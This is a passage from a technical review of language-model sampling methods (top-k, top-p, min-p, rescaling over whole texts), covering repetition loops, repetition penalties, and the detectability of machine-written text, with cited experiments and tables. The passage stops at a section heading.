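They argue that the two methods should not be compared at the same k. At the same k, q* is less diverse than q, as their own experiment also shows. Someone who wants a certain level of diversity would choose a larger k for q* than for q, and would then get more probable texts from q* than from q.

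They also object to MAUVE because their notion of quality concerns single texts. A model that always answered a request for a joke with the same good joke would have high quality and no diversity. Its MAUVE score would be lower because it never tells the other jokes humans tell, so a low score for q* may reflect a lack of variety.

They suspect, though, that text length matters most, since their own texts were all equally long.

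We can roughly check the first objection with the published numbers for the 2.8-billion-parameter model by pairing each setting of q with the setting of q* that has the closest self-BLEU.

| Step by step | Self-BLEU | MAUVE | Rescaled once | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 10 | 0.0047 | 0.084 | Top-k, 500 | 0.0032 | 0.105 |
| Top-k, 100 | 0.0015 | 0.377 | Top-k, 1,000 | 0.0017 | 0.154 |
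| Top-k, 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.489 | Top-k, 5,000 | 0.0007 | 0.374 |

The gap closes at the heaviest truncation. It shrinks in the other two rows, but q still scores higher in both. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in all three rows. Self-BLEU is a different measure from entropy, and text length affects it. The difference in diversity thus explains part of the gap, and the rest may come from length or noise.

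The objection about length also has a weakness, because in ordinary use a model decides when to stop, and a sampler that makes it stop after a tenth of the usual length makes its behaviour worse. Fixing the length is a sensible way to isolate the other effects, but it leaves out one of the main effects of rescaling once. Kempton and Burrell say that fixing the length let them avoid choosing whether to measure quality per text or per token.

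### A comparison with human judges

Zhang and colleagues had already run a test that meets most of these objections, but it studied temperature instead of truncation. They compared methods at equal entropy, fixed the length at 30 tokens, and asked people to judge quality.

Their method, selective sampling, draws whole texts from the unaltered model and accepts likelier ones more often, so that the accepted texts follow the distribution given by a single temperature over whole texts. Applying temperature at each step can give a different result even in tiny cases. In their example, A and B each start a text with probability 0.5. A leads to two texts with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, and B to two with 0.25 each. Temperature at each step can never favour A over B, because they are equally likely, but a temperature of 0.5 over whole texts gives A 57.6%, because it favours the text with probability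 0.4. To avoid the likelihood trap, selective sampling also rejects every text with a log-likelihood above −58.09.

They compared selective sampling with temperature, top-k and top-p at five settings each, using the first 20 words of 48 articles as prompts. Crowdworkers rated nearly 10,000 continuations, five at a time, which yielded over 38,000 paired comparisons. At equal entropy, selective sampling did worse than all the other methods.

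This is the most direct human evidence that sampling over whole texts can make text worse, but it doesn't apply neatly to truncation. Gareev and colleagues note that the likelihood cut-off makes the comparison less clean, and that the experiment appears in the preprint but not in the later workshop paper. The cut-off was the same for every prompt, so it rejected almost no samples on some prompts and nearly half on others, keeping the less likely ones.

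Zhang and colleagues' other explanation is that a text's total likelihood doesn't show how the probability is spread over its tokens. A log-likelihood of −60 could come from 30 tokens with a probability of 0.14 each, or from 29 tokens at 0.19 and one bizarre token at 0.000006. To test this, they paired texts from each method with pure samples of the same total likelihood. Raters clearly preferred texts written at a temperature of 0.7, but the differences were less clear for the other methods. Selective sampling can accept a text with one bizarre token. Under truncation, both q and q* exclude most such tokens, so q has less of an advantage in avoiding them.

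The same ratings indirectly test whether distortion makes text worse. At high entropy, top-k, top-p and temperature were about equally good. At low entropy, raters preferred top-p to top-k and top-k to temperature. Top-p also has the smallest distortion in Kempton and Burrell's measurements, which fits their view. But temperature, which raters liked least, distorts less than top-k. Temperature never removes the tail, which could explain why it ranked last, whether or not distortion makes text worse.

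Raters often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the ranking of methods held up when Zhang and colleagues split their raters into two pools and repeated the test.

### Later tests

A related experiment, on a different kind of deletion, avoids both proxies by testing on real text. Software splits each text into tokens in one standard way, but a model also gives probability to other ways of splitting the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) compares deleting these other splits step by step with deleting them once over whole texts. Neither method rules out the standard split of any human text, so one can measure how well the model predicts human writing after each kind of deletion.

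On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, rescaling once was significantly better for every model. For one small model, the number of bits needed to predict a text fell from 201.0 to 200.7 with step-by-step rescaling and to 199.1 with a single rescaling. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, step-by-step rescaling sometimes did better. The deleted probability is generally tiny here, so the gains are small, but neither form of rescaling is always better, even on a neutral measure. The same measure can't compare truncated samplers, because they give many human texts zero probability.

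Zenn and Geiping tested whether log-likelihood indicates quality in newer models, the Qwen and Olmo families with up to 8 billion parameters. They used tasks with checkable answers, so they could measure quality by correctness instead of human ratings. Across different questions in a dataset, likelier answers were more often right. When they compared repeated answers to the same question, the correlation between likelihood and correctness was negative about as often as positive, except on a set of maths problems, where it was positive on average. Changing a sampler's settings usually produced likelier answers but did not reliably produce more correct ones.

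The relevant comparison for sampling is between answers to the same question, because a sampler chooses among continuations of a single prompt. On most of these tasks, then, the higher log-likelihood of q* would not indicate better answers. Zenn and Geiping didn't test q* itself.

On short-answer tasks, even big differences between distributions may have little effect on quality. Khanbayov and Kurban compared eight pairs of truncation settings on Qwen3-1.7B and grade-school maths problems. For the default pair, min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95, they ran both samplers with shared random draws, so each pair of texts stayed identical until the two rules led to different tokens. About 94% of the text pairs diverged within 1,024 tokens. But accuracy differed by at most about 2.4 percentage points in any of the eight pairs of settings.

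This compares one step-by-step rule with another and includes no open-ended writing, where the distortion should matter most. Benchmarks may also be too small to detect a modest effect. Khanbayov and Kurban estimate that, with one answer per question from each sampler, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy takes roughly 14,700 to 23,700 questions, depending on the pair of samplers. Sharing the random draws and sampling eight answers per question would make their maths benchmark large enough to detect that difference for the default pair.

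## Does truncation cause repetition?

A language model that has written the same phrase several times becomes more likely to write it again. Models also loop without truncation, so truncation does not create this tendency, but it can delete the tokens that would have ended the loop.

### Why models loop

Holtzman and colleagues repeated phrases and measured the probability a language model gave to another copy. The probability rose with every repetition for nearly all the phrases they tried, regardless of length, and even for phrases of randomly chosen words.

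In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) found the same in eleven newer instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences repeated up to 200 times and recorded the probability of each next token of the sentence. This probability climbed steeply over the first few copies. After 200 copies, the odds in favor of a typical token continuing the loop were about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B and over 60 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B.

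*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) groups explanations of repetition by whether they attribute it to the training text or to the trained network, especially the parts that copy. The first explanation rests on the finding that models trained on more repetitive text write more repetitively. For the second, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the copying parts as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, and neurons further along in the network that strengthen the copying. The two explanations are compatible, because repetition in the training text also affects whether induction heads form.

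Looping became rarer as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models problems from the AIME, a high-school maths contest, and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, while the 32-billion-parameter model whose outputs it had learned from looped in 4%. Harder problems also produced more loops. If the smaller model had learned the larger one's distribution perfectly, it would loop no more often, so Pipis and colleagues attributed much of the looping to errors in learning.

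They reproduced one such error in a toy maze. The training examples moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction the model could not learn which of five paths was right, so it split the 0.7 evenly among them, giving each 0.14. Going back was then the most likely single move, so greedy decoding chose it repeatedly. In a second experiment, they replaced one training example in a thousand with a pure loop. That barely changed the model's early choices, but once a trace had started looping, the probability of going back rose towards 1.

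*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tests, including closed ones. Reasoning models fall into loops of numbers about as often as other models do, but they fall into loops of whole statements much more often. Statement loops usually follow a burst of sentences in which the model reconsiders its work.

### How truncation closes the exit

Suppose a model is in a loop and gives the loop's next token a probability of 0.95 at every step. Pure sampling then has a 0.05 probability of leaving the loop at each step, so on average it leaves at the 20th token.

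When the looping token has probability 0.95, top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token and rescales its probability to 1, so the loop never ends. Min-p at 0.1 has the same effect, because it removes every token below 0.095 and the other tokens total only 0.05. Top-k at 40 keeps 39 other tokens. If their combined probability is 0.04, the looping token's probability rises to 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

| Rule | Tokens kept | Chance of continuing the loop | Average tokens until the loop ends |
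|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | all | 0.95 | 20 |
| Top-k, 40 | 40 | 0.96 | 25 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | never ends |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | never ends |

Truncation causes repetition by deleting tokens, not by rescaling the ones that remain. If only one token is left, it gets probability 1 under any rescaling. Rescaling once over whole texts doesn't fix this either, and Gareev and colleagues listed loops among the reasons texts from q* scored badly.

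Chen and Wang call a step locked when the sampler can only continue the loop. They prove that top-p with a threshold above one half locks a step exactly when the looping token's probability reaches the threshold. Min-p locks it exactly when every other token's probability falls below the set fraction of the looping token's. Min-p can therefore lock a step at a much lower probability than top-p when there are many alternatives and each is unlikely. If the maze had 50 paths instead of five, and each move were a single token, going back would still have probability 0.3 and each path would have 0.014. Min-p at 0.1 would remove every token below 0.03, including all 50 paths, so the model could only go back. With top-p at 0.9, the sampler would keep 43 paths and the model would go back a third of the time.

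The order of the rules also affects whether a loop can end. If a looping token has probability 0.88, top-p at 0.9 keeps at least one alternative. But if top-k runs first and keeps 0.97 of the probability, renormalizing raises the token to 0.907, and top-p then removes every other token. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before top-p lowers the original probability at which this happens from 0.9 to about 0.82.

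The calculation in the table assumes that the looping token's probability is constant. In a real loop it varies from one token of the phrase to the next, and a single uncertain position is enough to let sampling leave the loop. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token phrase have probability 0.99 and the tenth has 0.6. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps some other tokens at the tenth position, so sampling leaves the loop at least a third of the time on each pass.

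A loop can become harder to leave as it repeats, because the probability of the repeated tokens rises with each copy. Top-p may allow other tokens at first, then exclude them after a few copies, once every repeated token's probability exceeds the threshold. Even pure sampling can stay in a loop forever if the chance of leaving shrinks fast enough. Suppose that chance is 20% during the first copy and halves with each further copy. The chances of staying through each copy, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on, multiply to about 0.65, so about 65% of such loops would never end. If the chance of leaving never falls below some fixed level above zero, every loop ends eventually.

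To see which case real models resemble, Chen and Wang tested each of eleven models on 150 repeated sentences and other snippets, checking whether each loop was still locked during the last ten copies. Top-p at 0.9 locked 71% to 100% of them, depending on the model, and min-p at 0.1 locked 85% to 100%. Pure sampling locked none. But after 200 copies, the typical chance that pure sampling would leave the loop during one more copy ranged from about 1 in 10 in Llama 3.2 3B to about 1 in 6,300 in Qwen3 8B. At Qwen3 8B's rate, a loop of 20 tokens would last about 126,000 tokens, longer than most output limits.

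### How many loops truncation adds

The locking test starts after a loop has begun. A sampler also affects how often loops start, so counting the finished texts that contain loops is a better measure. Chen and Wang had two models write JSON, tables, lists and other structured output, 360 times per setting, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table shows how many texts were still looping at the limit. The developers' settings are temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for Qwen3, and temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 for Llama.

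| Sampler | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 (7%) | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 (15%) | 40 (11%) |
| Developers' settings | 59 (16%) | 54 (15%) |

Lowering the temperature added 29 loops for Qwen3 and 40 for Llama. Truncation then added 6 and 14, which could be due to chance. Truncation might add more at temperature 1, where there are fewer loops to begin with.

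A low temperature makes a loop much harder to leave, even though it removes no tokens. In the example where the looping token has probability 0.95, suppose 50 other tokens have probability 0.001 each. At a temperature of 0.6, their combined probability falls from 0.05 to about 0.0005, and the average length of the loop grows from 20 tokens to about 1,800. With top-p the loop would never end, but in a text that stops at 3,000 tokens, the two often look the same.

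Models loop much less often when writing prose than when producing structured output. With the developers' settings, Qwen3 looped in none of its prose texts and 21% of its structured ones, while Llama looped in 7% and 16%. These figures include loops that ended before the limit. A larger model also looped less often. On a different set of prompts, a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters looped in 4.5% of its texts, compared with 15.6% for Qwen3 4B.

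The GPT-2 results of Holtzman and colleagues fit this pattern. Top-k and top-p alone, at their usual settings, raised the share of texts that ended in a loop by well under one percentage point over pure sampling. With top-k at 40 and a temperature of 0.7, 8.86% of texts ended in a loop.

The choice of truncation rule matters more once the text already contains repetition, such as when a user pastes it in. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* tests this with the openings of 101 popular Wikipedia biographies, repeating the last three tokens of each five more times. GPT-2 Large then kept repeating in 47% of its continuations under top-p, compared with 23% under epsilon-sampling, which deletes only tokens below a small fixed probability, and 26% under eta-sampling. Top-p did worse on all four sizes of GPT-2, as one would expect, because it cuts hardest where the model is most certain.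 All three samplers truncate, so changing which tokens are deleted can halve the rate of repetition.

### Boredom and confusion

Tightening a cut-off makes repetition more common. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Mirostat*, using the smallest GPT-2 and measuring surprise, the negative logarithm of a token's probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/32 has 5 bits.

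Basu and colleagues generated texts of 900 tokens and tracked the average surprise as each text grew. With small k or p, the average surprise fell and the text became increasingly repetitive, which they call the boredom trap. With large k or p, it rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. At some settings in between, it levelled off, as it does in human writing. For a prompt about the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing meeting in 1943, top-p at 0.4 repeated one sentence about Turing's work on a cipher several times, with an average surprise of 1.5 bits. Pure sampling produced near-nonsense at 6.3 bits, and the human original had 5.3.

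In a plot of repetition against average surprise, top-k, top-p and different temperatures all fell on the same curve. Repetition of whole sentences almost vanished above about 2.5 to 3 bits of average surprise. This suggests that the amount of repetition depends on how predictable the text is, whichever sampling method produced it. But the curve does not show which causes which, because repeated text is easy for a model to predict, so a loop lowers the average surprise however it started.

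The Mirostat sampler provides a more direct test of the causal claim because it holds surprise near a target. After each token, it compares the token's surprise with the target and raises or lowers k for the next step. During a loop, surprise falls, so k grows and tokens that had been cut become available again. With a target of 3 bits, the texts had little repetition at any length. With a target of 1.8 bits, the sampler still repeated phrases because a target that low favors predictable text.

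Basu and colleagues also asked 43 people to rate continuations of one prompt. Texts with an average surprise of 3 bits scored best, and top-p and Mirostat scored about the same when their texts had the same average surprise. Mirostat's advantage is that a user can set the surprise to 3 bits directly, whereas with a fixed k or p it varies from text to text. However, Mirostat can't force the model out of a loop. If the token that continues the loop has probability 0.9999, even sampling from the full vocabulary picks a different token only about once in 10,000 steps.

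### Texts that never end

A truncation rule that deletes the end marker at every step produces endless text. Suppose the end marker has probability 0.01 at every step but always ranks 41st or lower. Pure sampling then ends the text after 100 tokens on average, while top-k with k = 40 never ends it. This can happen without repetition, but it also happens when truncation locks the text into a loop, because the end marker is among the tokens deleted at each step.

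Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) prove in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that truncation can stop a model from ever ending its text. They build a small network that ends its texts with probability 1 under pure sampling, but never ends them under any truncation rule that deletes at least one token per step. The network always ranks the end marker last, so these rules delete it every time. The network's internal values are bounded, so the marker's probability never falls below some fixed level ξ. Under pure sampling, the chance that the text is still going after t steps is therefore at most (1 − ξ)ᵗ, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

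The theorem shows what could happen with a badly behaved model, so the researchers also measured what trained models do. They trained two kinds of recurrent network, an older design than today's models use, on sentences from Wikipedia. They then counted how many generated texts reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example.

| Method | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
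|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Top-k, 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Top-p, 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Top-p, 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.02% |

Truncated sampling almost always stopped, even at settings far tighter than usual. The great majority of failures to stop came from greedy decoding, and they were worse in a larger model. With greedy decoding, a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia reached the 500-token limit in 37.91% of its texts.

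Welleck and colleagues propose keeping the end marker in the allowed set at every step. They prove that text sampled with top-k or top-p then always ends if text sampled from the full model does. That can still take a long time. If the end marker has probability 0.001 in the loop where each repeated token has probability 0.95, top-p would keep only those two tokens and draw the end marker about once in 950 steps. The text would also stop in the middle of the loop.

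### What repetition penalties cost

Most software offers a repetition penalty, which runs before the cut-off rule and lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A token's score is the raw number that the model turns into a probability. Like truncation, the penalty works on one step at a time and does not account for the text that would follow the replacement token.

A fixed penalty can leave a loop locked. If it takes 2 points off the looping token's score, top-p at 0.9 locks the loop once the token's probability before the penalty reaches 0.985 instead of 0.9, which may well happen after more copies. In ten of Chen and Wang's eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 point, which does not grow with repetition, left 77% to 100% of the test loops locked. A frequency penalty, which grows with every appearance, left none locked when it counted over the whole text. But it also penalizes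 ordinary words. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked for lists and tables, a weak frequency penalty cut the share of requested items it produced from 66% to 43%.

The most common repetition penalty divides positive scores by a set number, such as 1.1 or 1.3, and multiplies negative ones by it. Hollows (2026), in *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, shows that this makes the strength of the penalty arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the size of the penalty. At 1.3, a token with a score of 20 loses 4.6 points, so an unpenalised token that was 100 times less likely can overtake it. If every score were 10 points higher, the same token would lose 6.9 points, and an unpenalised token 1,000 times less likely could overtake it.

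Repetition penalties harm structured output most because its format requires repetition. JSON, for example, needs the same quotation marks, commas and braces repeatedly. Hollows asked a 7-billion-parameter coding model to fill in 200 real JSON formats. The share of valid outputs was 97% with no penalty, 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 (Ollama's default), and 23% at 1.3.

A newer penalty called DRY (short for "don't repeat yourself") targets loops more precisely. It lowers a token's score only if that token would extend a word-for-word copy of earlier text, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. Weidmann, who invented DRY, tested it with Roush and colleagues on models with up to 120 billion parameters in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). On the three main models, the share of steps that continued an earlier passage fell by 47%, and Llama 3 70B did as well with DRY as without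 it on tests of conversation, knowledge and maths. An older remedy, which forbids any repeated run of words, lowered the same model's scores on the knowledge and maths tests by more than ten points. Chen and Wang found larger losses from DRY on smaller models, where it lowered accuracy on two maths benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Derivations often reuse the same expressions, and DRY starts to penalise a copy at the third token.

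DRY also misses some loops. To protect formatting, it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so in a loop of short lines the copy never gets long enough for a large penalty. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between these symbols. In the runs they pooled, the number of loops with at most five tokens between symbols rose from 70 to 83 under DRY. DRY can therefore push a model out of one loop and into another that it misses. When Chen and Wang asked for repetition, such as a chorus after each verse of a song, the two models they tested complied more than 90% of the time without DRY and about 10% of the time with it.

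## Does truncation make texts more alike and less like human writing?

A truncated sampler can't produce any text that contains a deleted token. How much this matters depends on how often people use the tokens the rules delete, which one can measure by running a model over human writing.

### How often people choose a deleted token

For *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias and colleagues tested truncation rules using five open models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters and 5,261 human texts from novels, Wikipedia and news reports. At each position they gave the model the human text so far, worked out which tokens a rule would keep, and checked whether the writer's next token was one of them. The last column of the table, calculated from their rates, gives the share of 100-token human passages that the sampler could produce if each token's risk of exclusion were independent of the others.

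| Rule | Human tokens excluded | 100-token passages within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 10 | 18.1% | 1 in 470 million |
| Top-k, 50 | 8.1% | 0.02% |
| Top-k, 100 | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 8.0% | 0.02% |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| Top-p, 0.99 | 0.8% | 45% |

With top-p at 0.9, the chance that a 100-token passage contains no excluded tokens is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,200. This assumes that exclusions are independent. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that they may not be, and this could change the last column a lot. If excluded tokens came in groups of four, a 100-token passage would contain two groups on average, and about 14% of passages would contain none.

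Long passages that top-k sampling could produce seem to be rare in human writing. In *TempTest*, Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025) searched 500 human-written stories for runs of at least 30 tokens in which every token ranked among a model's 50 most likely, and found such runs in only 61 stories. Any 100-token run contains a 30-token run, so at most 61 stories, or about 12%, could have included a 100-token passage that top-k sampling with k = 50 could produce.

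The token a human writer chooses is the model's top-ranked token about half the time, and its median rank is 1 or 2. The mean rank is much higher, between 50 and 155 depending on the kind of text, because a few of the writer's choices rank very low.

Those choices are mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words. In a separate test on 600 passages with three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k at 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words such as "the" and "of". Raising k to 50 reduced the rate for function words to 2.7%, but top-k still excluded 24.4% of the tokens in content words. These models are weaker than the ones in the table, so their rates are higher.

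Some of the human texts were probably in the models' training data, which would make the writers' choices look more predictable than they are. To check for this, Garcés Arias and colleagues tested a news passage from January 2026, after training had ended for all the models. Top-k at 10 excluded 24.6% of its tokens under GPT2-XL and 14.8% under Qwen2, compared with an average of 15.7% for news. One passage isn't enough to be sure, but the result gives no sign that memorisation greatly lowered the exclusion rate for the other texts.

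### Exclusion follows the deleted probability

The share of human tokens that a truncation rule excludes is close to the share of probability it deletes. In this analysis, top-k at 10 deleted 18% of the probability on average and excluded 18.8% of human tokens. Top-p at 0.6 deleted 28% and excluded 29.6%, and top-p at 0.95 deleted 4% and excluded 4.7%.

Truncation would exclude some of the tokens people choose even if the model were perfectly calibrated. If such a model gives the deleted tokens a total probability of 8%, people will choose one of them 8% of the time. A high exclusion rate therefore mostly reflects how much probability the rule deletes, and doesn't mean that the model is bad at predicting people. A better model would lower the rate only by putting more of its probability on fewer tokens.

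People choose the deleted tokens about as often as the model predicts. This is evidence against the theory that truncation removes errors left by training. If the deleted probability were all error, people would almost never choose those tokens, however much probability the model gave them. The finding matches the case in the four-symbol language where people do write c or d after b.

However, a model can give the deleted tokens the right total probability and still be wrong about almost every one of them. Suppose they hold 8% of the probability, spread over 10,000 words, and people also choose from those words 8% of the time but only ever use the 50 that fit. Pure samples from Llama 2 were much less predictable than human text, so models do make errors of this kind, at least once they are continuing their own writing. A cut-off that uses only probability deletes the 50 words that fit along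 with the 9,950 that don't.

Rules that delete tokens below a fixed or nearly fixed probability do somewhat better. In all five models, epsilon-sampling and eta-sampling each had a setting that excluded 23% to 38% fewer human tokens than top-p at 0.9 while keeping fewer candidates on average. At the loosest settings tested, they excluded 4.2% and 5.3% of human tokens, compared with 8.8% for top-p.

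All of this comes from deletion. Rescaling once over whole texts would leave exactly the same human passages out of reach.

### Telling truncated text from human text

If truncation removes the less predictable words that people use, the text should be more predictable than human writing, and a classifier should be able to detect it. Garcés Arias and colleagues generated 1.86 million texts from six open models with 59 combinations of method and setting. They trained simple classifiers on two features of each text, how likely it was under a reference model and how rarely it repeated short word sequences.

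Detection was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The average across all the combinations was about 0.97. Beam search was the easiest to detect, at 0.997, while top-p averaged 0.956 and top-k 0.948. Loosening top-p from 0.6 to 0.95 lowered the AUC from 0.978 to 0.935. For top-k, the AUC fell from 0.988 at k = 1 to 0.924 at k = 15, then rose to 0.955 at k = 50, which the truncation account doesn't predict.

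A classifier trained only on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, detected text from five newer models almost as well as classifiers trained on those models (0.949 against 0.950). The models evidently share some trait, and decoding is a plausible source because they used the same sampling methods. But the experiment can't show that truncation is the cause.

The grid's results are harder to interpret because it ran with the generation library's default settings, which truncated some texts more than their labels indicate. If the library was Hugging Face's Transformers, whose default top-k is 50, a run labelled top-p 0.95 may also have had that top-k limit. So may a run labelled temperature 1, which would otherwise serve as the untruncated comparison. Kempton and colleagues report that at least three detection papers claimed to test pure sampling but had left the top-k default on.

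Garcés Arias and colleagues ran a smaller test that applied each rule alone. On Qwen2, replacing top-p at 0.9 with the loosest epsilon-sampling cut the exclusion rate from 9.2% to 4.1% and the detection AUC by about 0.15. On GPT2-XL, the same change cut the exclusion rate from 9.2% to 6.1%, but the AUC rose by 0.01 with one classifier and fell by 0.1 with another. Lower exclusion therefore went with harder detection on Qwen2, while the link was unclear on GPT2-XL. Neither model was tested without truncation.

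*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) gives cleaner evidence because only the sampler changed. One base model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, answered 2,000 prompts with pure sampling and 36 other settings. At high temperature its texts were gibberish, with perplexities in the thousands. A hidden default top-k of 50 would have prevented this, so it must have been off.

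The table shows vocabulary, measured as the average number of words before the share of distinct words drops below 72%. It also shows the AUC of Binoculars, a detector that needs no training and flags text that is less surprising than a model would expect.

| Text | Words before vocabulary thins out | AUC of Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.6 | – |
| Top-k, 10 | 51.0 | 0.99 |
| Top-k, 50 | 75.7 | 0.95 |
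| Top-k, 1,000 | 102.5 | 0.64 |
| Top-p, 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.00 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 69.8 | 0.97 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 0.02 |

Pure sampling scored 121.4 on vocabulary, above the human figure. The usual truncation settings all scored below the human figure, and mild ones such as top-k at 100 (81.7) and top-p at 0.95 (83.7) came closest to it. An AUC of 0.02 means that the detector separates human and machine text almost perfectly but labels them the wrong way round, because the machine text is more surprising than the human text. Tight truncation makes this model's writing too predictable, and loosening it moves the writing towards human levels and then past them.

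Machine text differs from human text even without truncation. When Dubois and colleagues trained a classifier on pure samples, it detected other pure samples with 96% accuracy. Such high scores may be partly due to quirks of the human training texts. Another classifier, trained on a mixture of all the settings, scored at least 95% on each of them, but its average fell to 72% when the researchers replaced the human news articles in the test with articles from another source.

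A text that is easy to identify as machine-written isn't necessarily bad. Across 300 texts, Garcés Arias and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between human ratings of quality and the classifier's estimate of how likely it was that a machine wrote the text.

### A detector built on the rescaling

The detectors so far respond mainly to predictable text. Kempton and colleagues built one that detects the rescaling itself. If a fair coin decides whether ordinary top-k or q* writes a text, the odds that top-k wrote it are exactly the text's local normalisation distortion, C divided by the product of Z. A text that passes through contexts with low retained mass is therefore more likely to have come from step-by-step sampling.

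They applied this to the runs of 30 or more tokens inside the top 50 in the human stories, all of which a simple detector would flag as machine text. For each run, they had Llama 3.1 write a passage of the same length from the same starting point with k = 50, then compared the average retained mass. People tend to stay inside the top 50 only where those tokens hold nearly all the probability, while the sampler always stays inside them. Retained mass separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.695, which is far from reliable, but the passages were short and the simple detector could not separate them at all.

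For top-p they could produce no comparable result because the signal was too weak, as one would expect from its small distortion.

The main version of TempTest targets text generated by temperature sampling. At a temperature below 1, the sampler divides at each step by a sum that is small where many tokens are plausible, which boosts texts that pass through open-ended contexts, as top-k does. TempTest combines these sums with the text's log-likelihood to compute the log odds that the text came from temperature sampling rather than pure sampling.

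On 50-token texts that five models wrote at temperature 0.8, TempTest had an average AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.936 for the best existing method and 0.813 for log-likelihood alone. The gain over log-likelihood was larger on Llama 3.1, the newest model, from an average of 0.71 to 0.89. When the scoring model was not the one that wrote the texts, TempTest's average fell to 0.815, close to the best alternative's 0.809.

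This is the best evidence that step-by-step rescaling makes text measurably less like human writing. The theory behind the test compares temperature sampling only with pure sampling. Kempton and colleagues rely on the observation that human text looks more like pure samples, and have no theoretical explanation for it. The result also doesn't show that readers would notice the difference, since a statistical test can detect differences too small to affect anyone's opinion of a text.

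### When different models give the same answer

A sampler might produce texts that each look human but closely resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied this with 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They had more than 70 models answer each request 50 times, using top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, where 1 means identical.

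For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers to the request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models gave 1,250 answers that formed two main clusters, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success.

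The study doesn't compare these similarities with those among human answers to the same requests. Answers to the same request share a topic, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues say that this only indicates the scale and isn't a matched baseline. If 50 people had been asked for the same metaphor, many would probably also have said a river.

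*The Truncation Blind Spot* offers truncation as one explanation for the convergence, because it confines different models to similar sets of tokens. With k = 10, models of different sizes in the same family shared many of their allowed tokens. On average, the tokens that both models allowed made up 59% of those that either allowed in the GPT-2 family, and 53% in the Qwen2 family. These figures compare models within a family, whereas the convergence is between families. Two models can also share allowed tokens and still write different things.

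Every answer in the main experiment was sampled with the same top-p, so the experiment alone can't show how much the cut-off contributed. But the arithmetic of top-p limits how large that contribution could be.

Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and gives "river" a probability of 0.60, "thief" 0.20 and "weaver" 0.12, with the remaining 0.08 spread evenly over 200 other words. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three and deletes the rest. This raises the probability of "river" to 0.65 and the chance that two answers use the same word from 41% to 49%. Pure sampling would also choose "river" most of the time. At a threshold of 0.9, top-p can multiply a token's probability by at most about 1.11 in a single step, so it can't make one idea the clear favourite when several are equally likely.

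Truncation does remove rare ideas, which are the ones people want when they ask a chatbot for something unusual. In 50 answers, pure sampling would produce about four that used one of the 200 other words, and top-p would produce none. The number of different metaphors would fall from about seven to three, but the average similarity between pairs of answers would hardly change.

Top-k is more restrictive when many options are about equally likely. If 1,000 metaphors were equally likely, top-k at 50 would leave 50 of them, and the chance of two answers matching would rise from 0.1% to 2%. Top-p at 0.9 would leave 900. Truncation can therefore make a model's outputs much more alike if the model spreads its probability widely. Whether current assistants still spread it widely depends on their post-training.

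### Post-training as the rival cause

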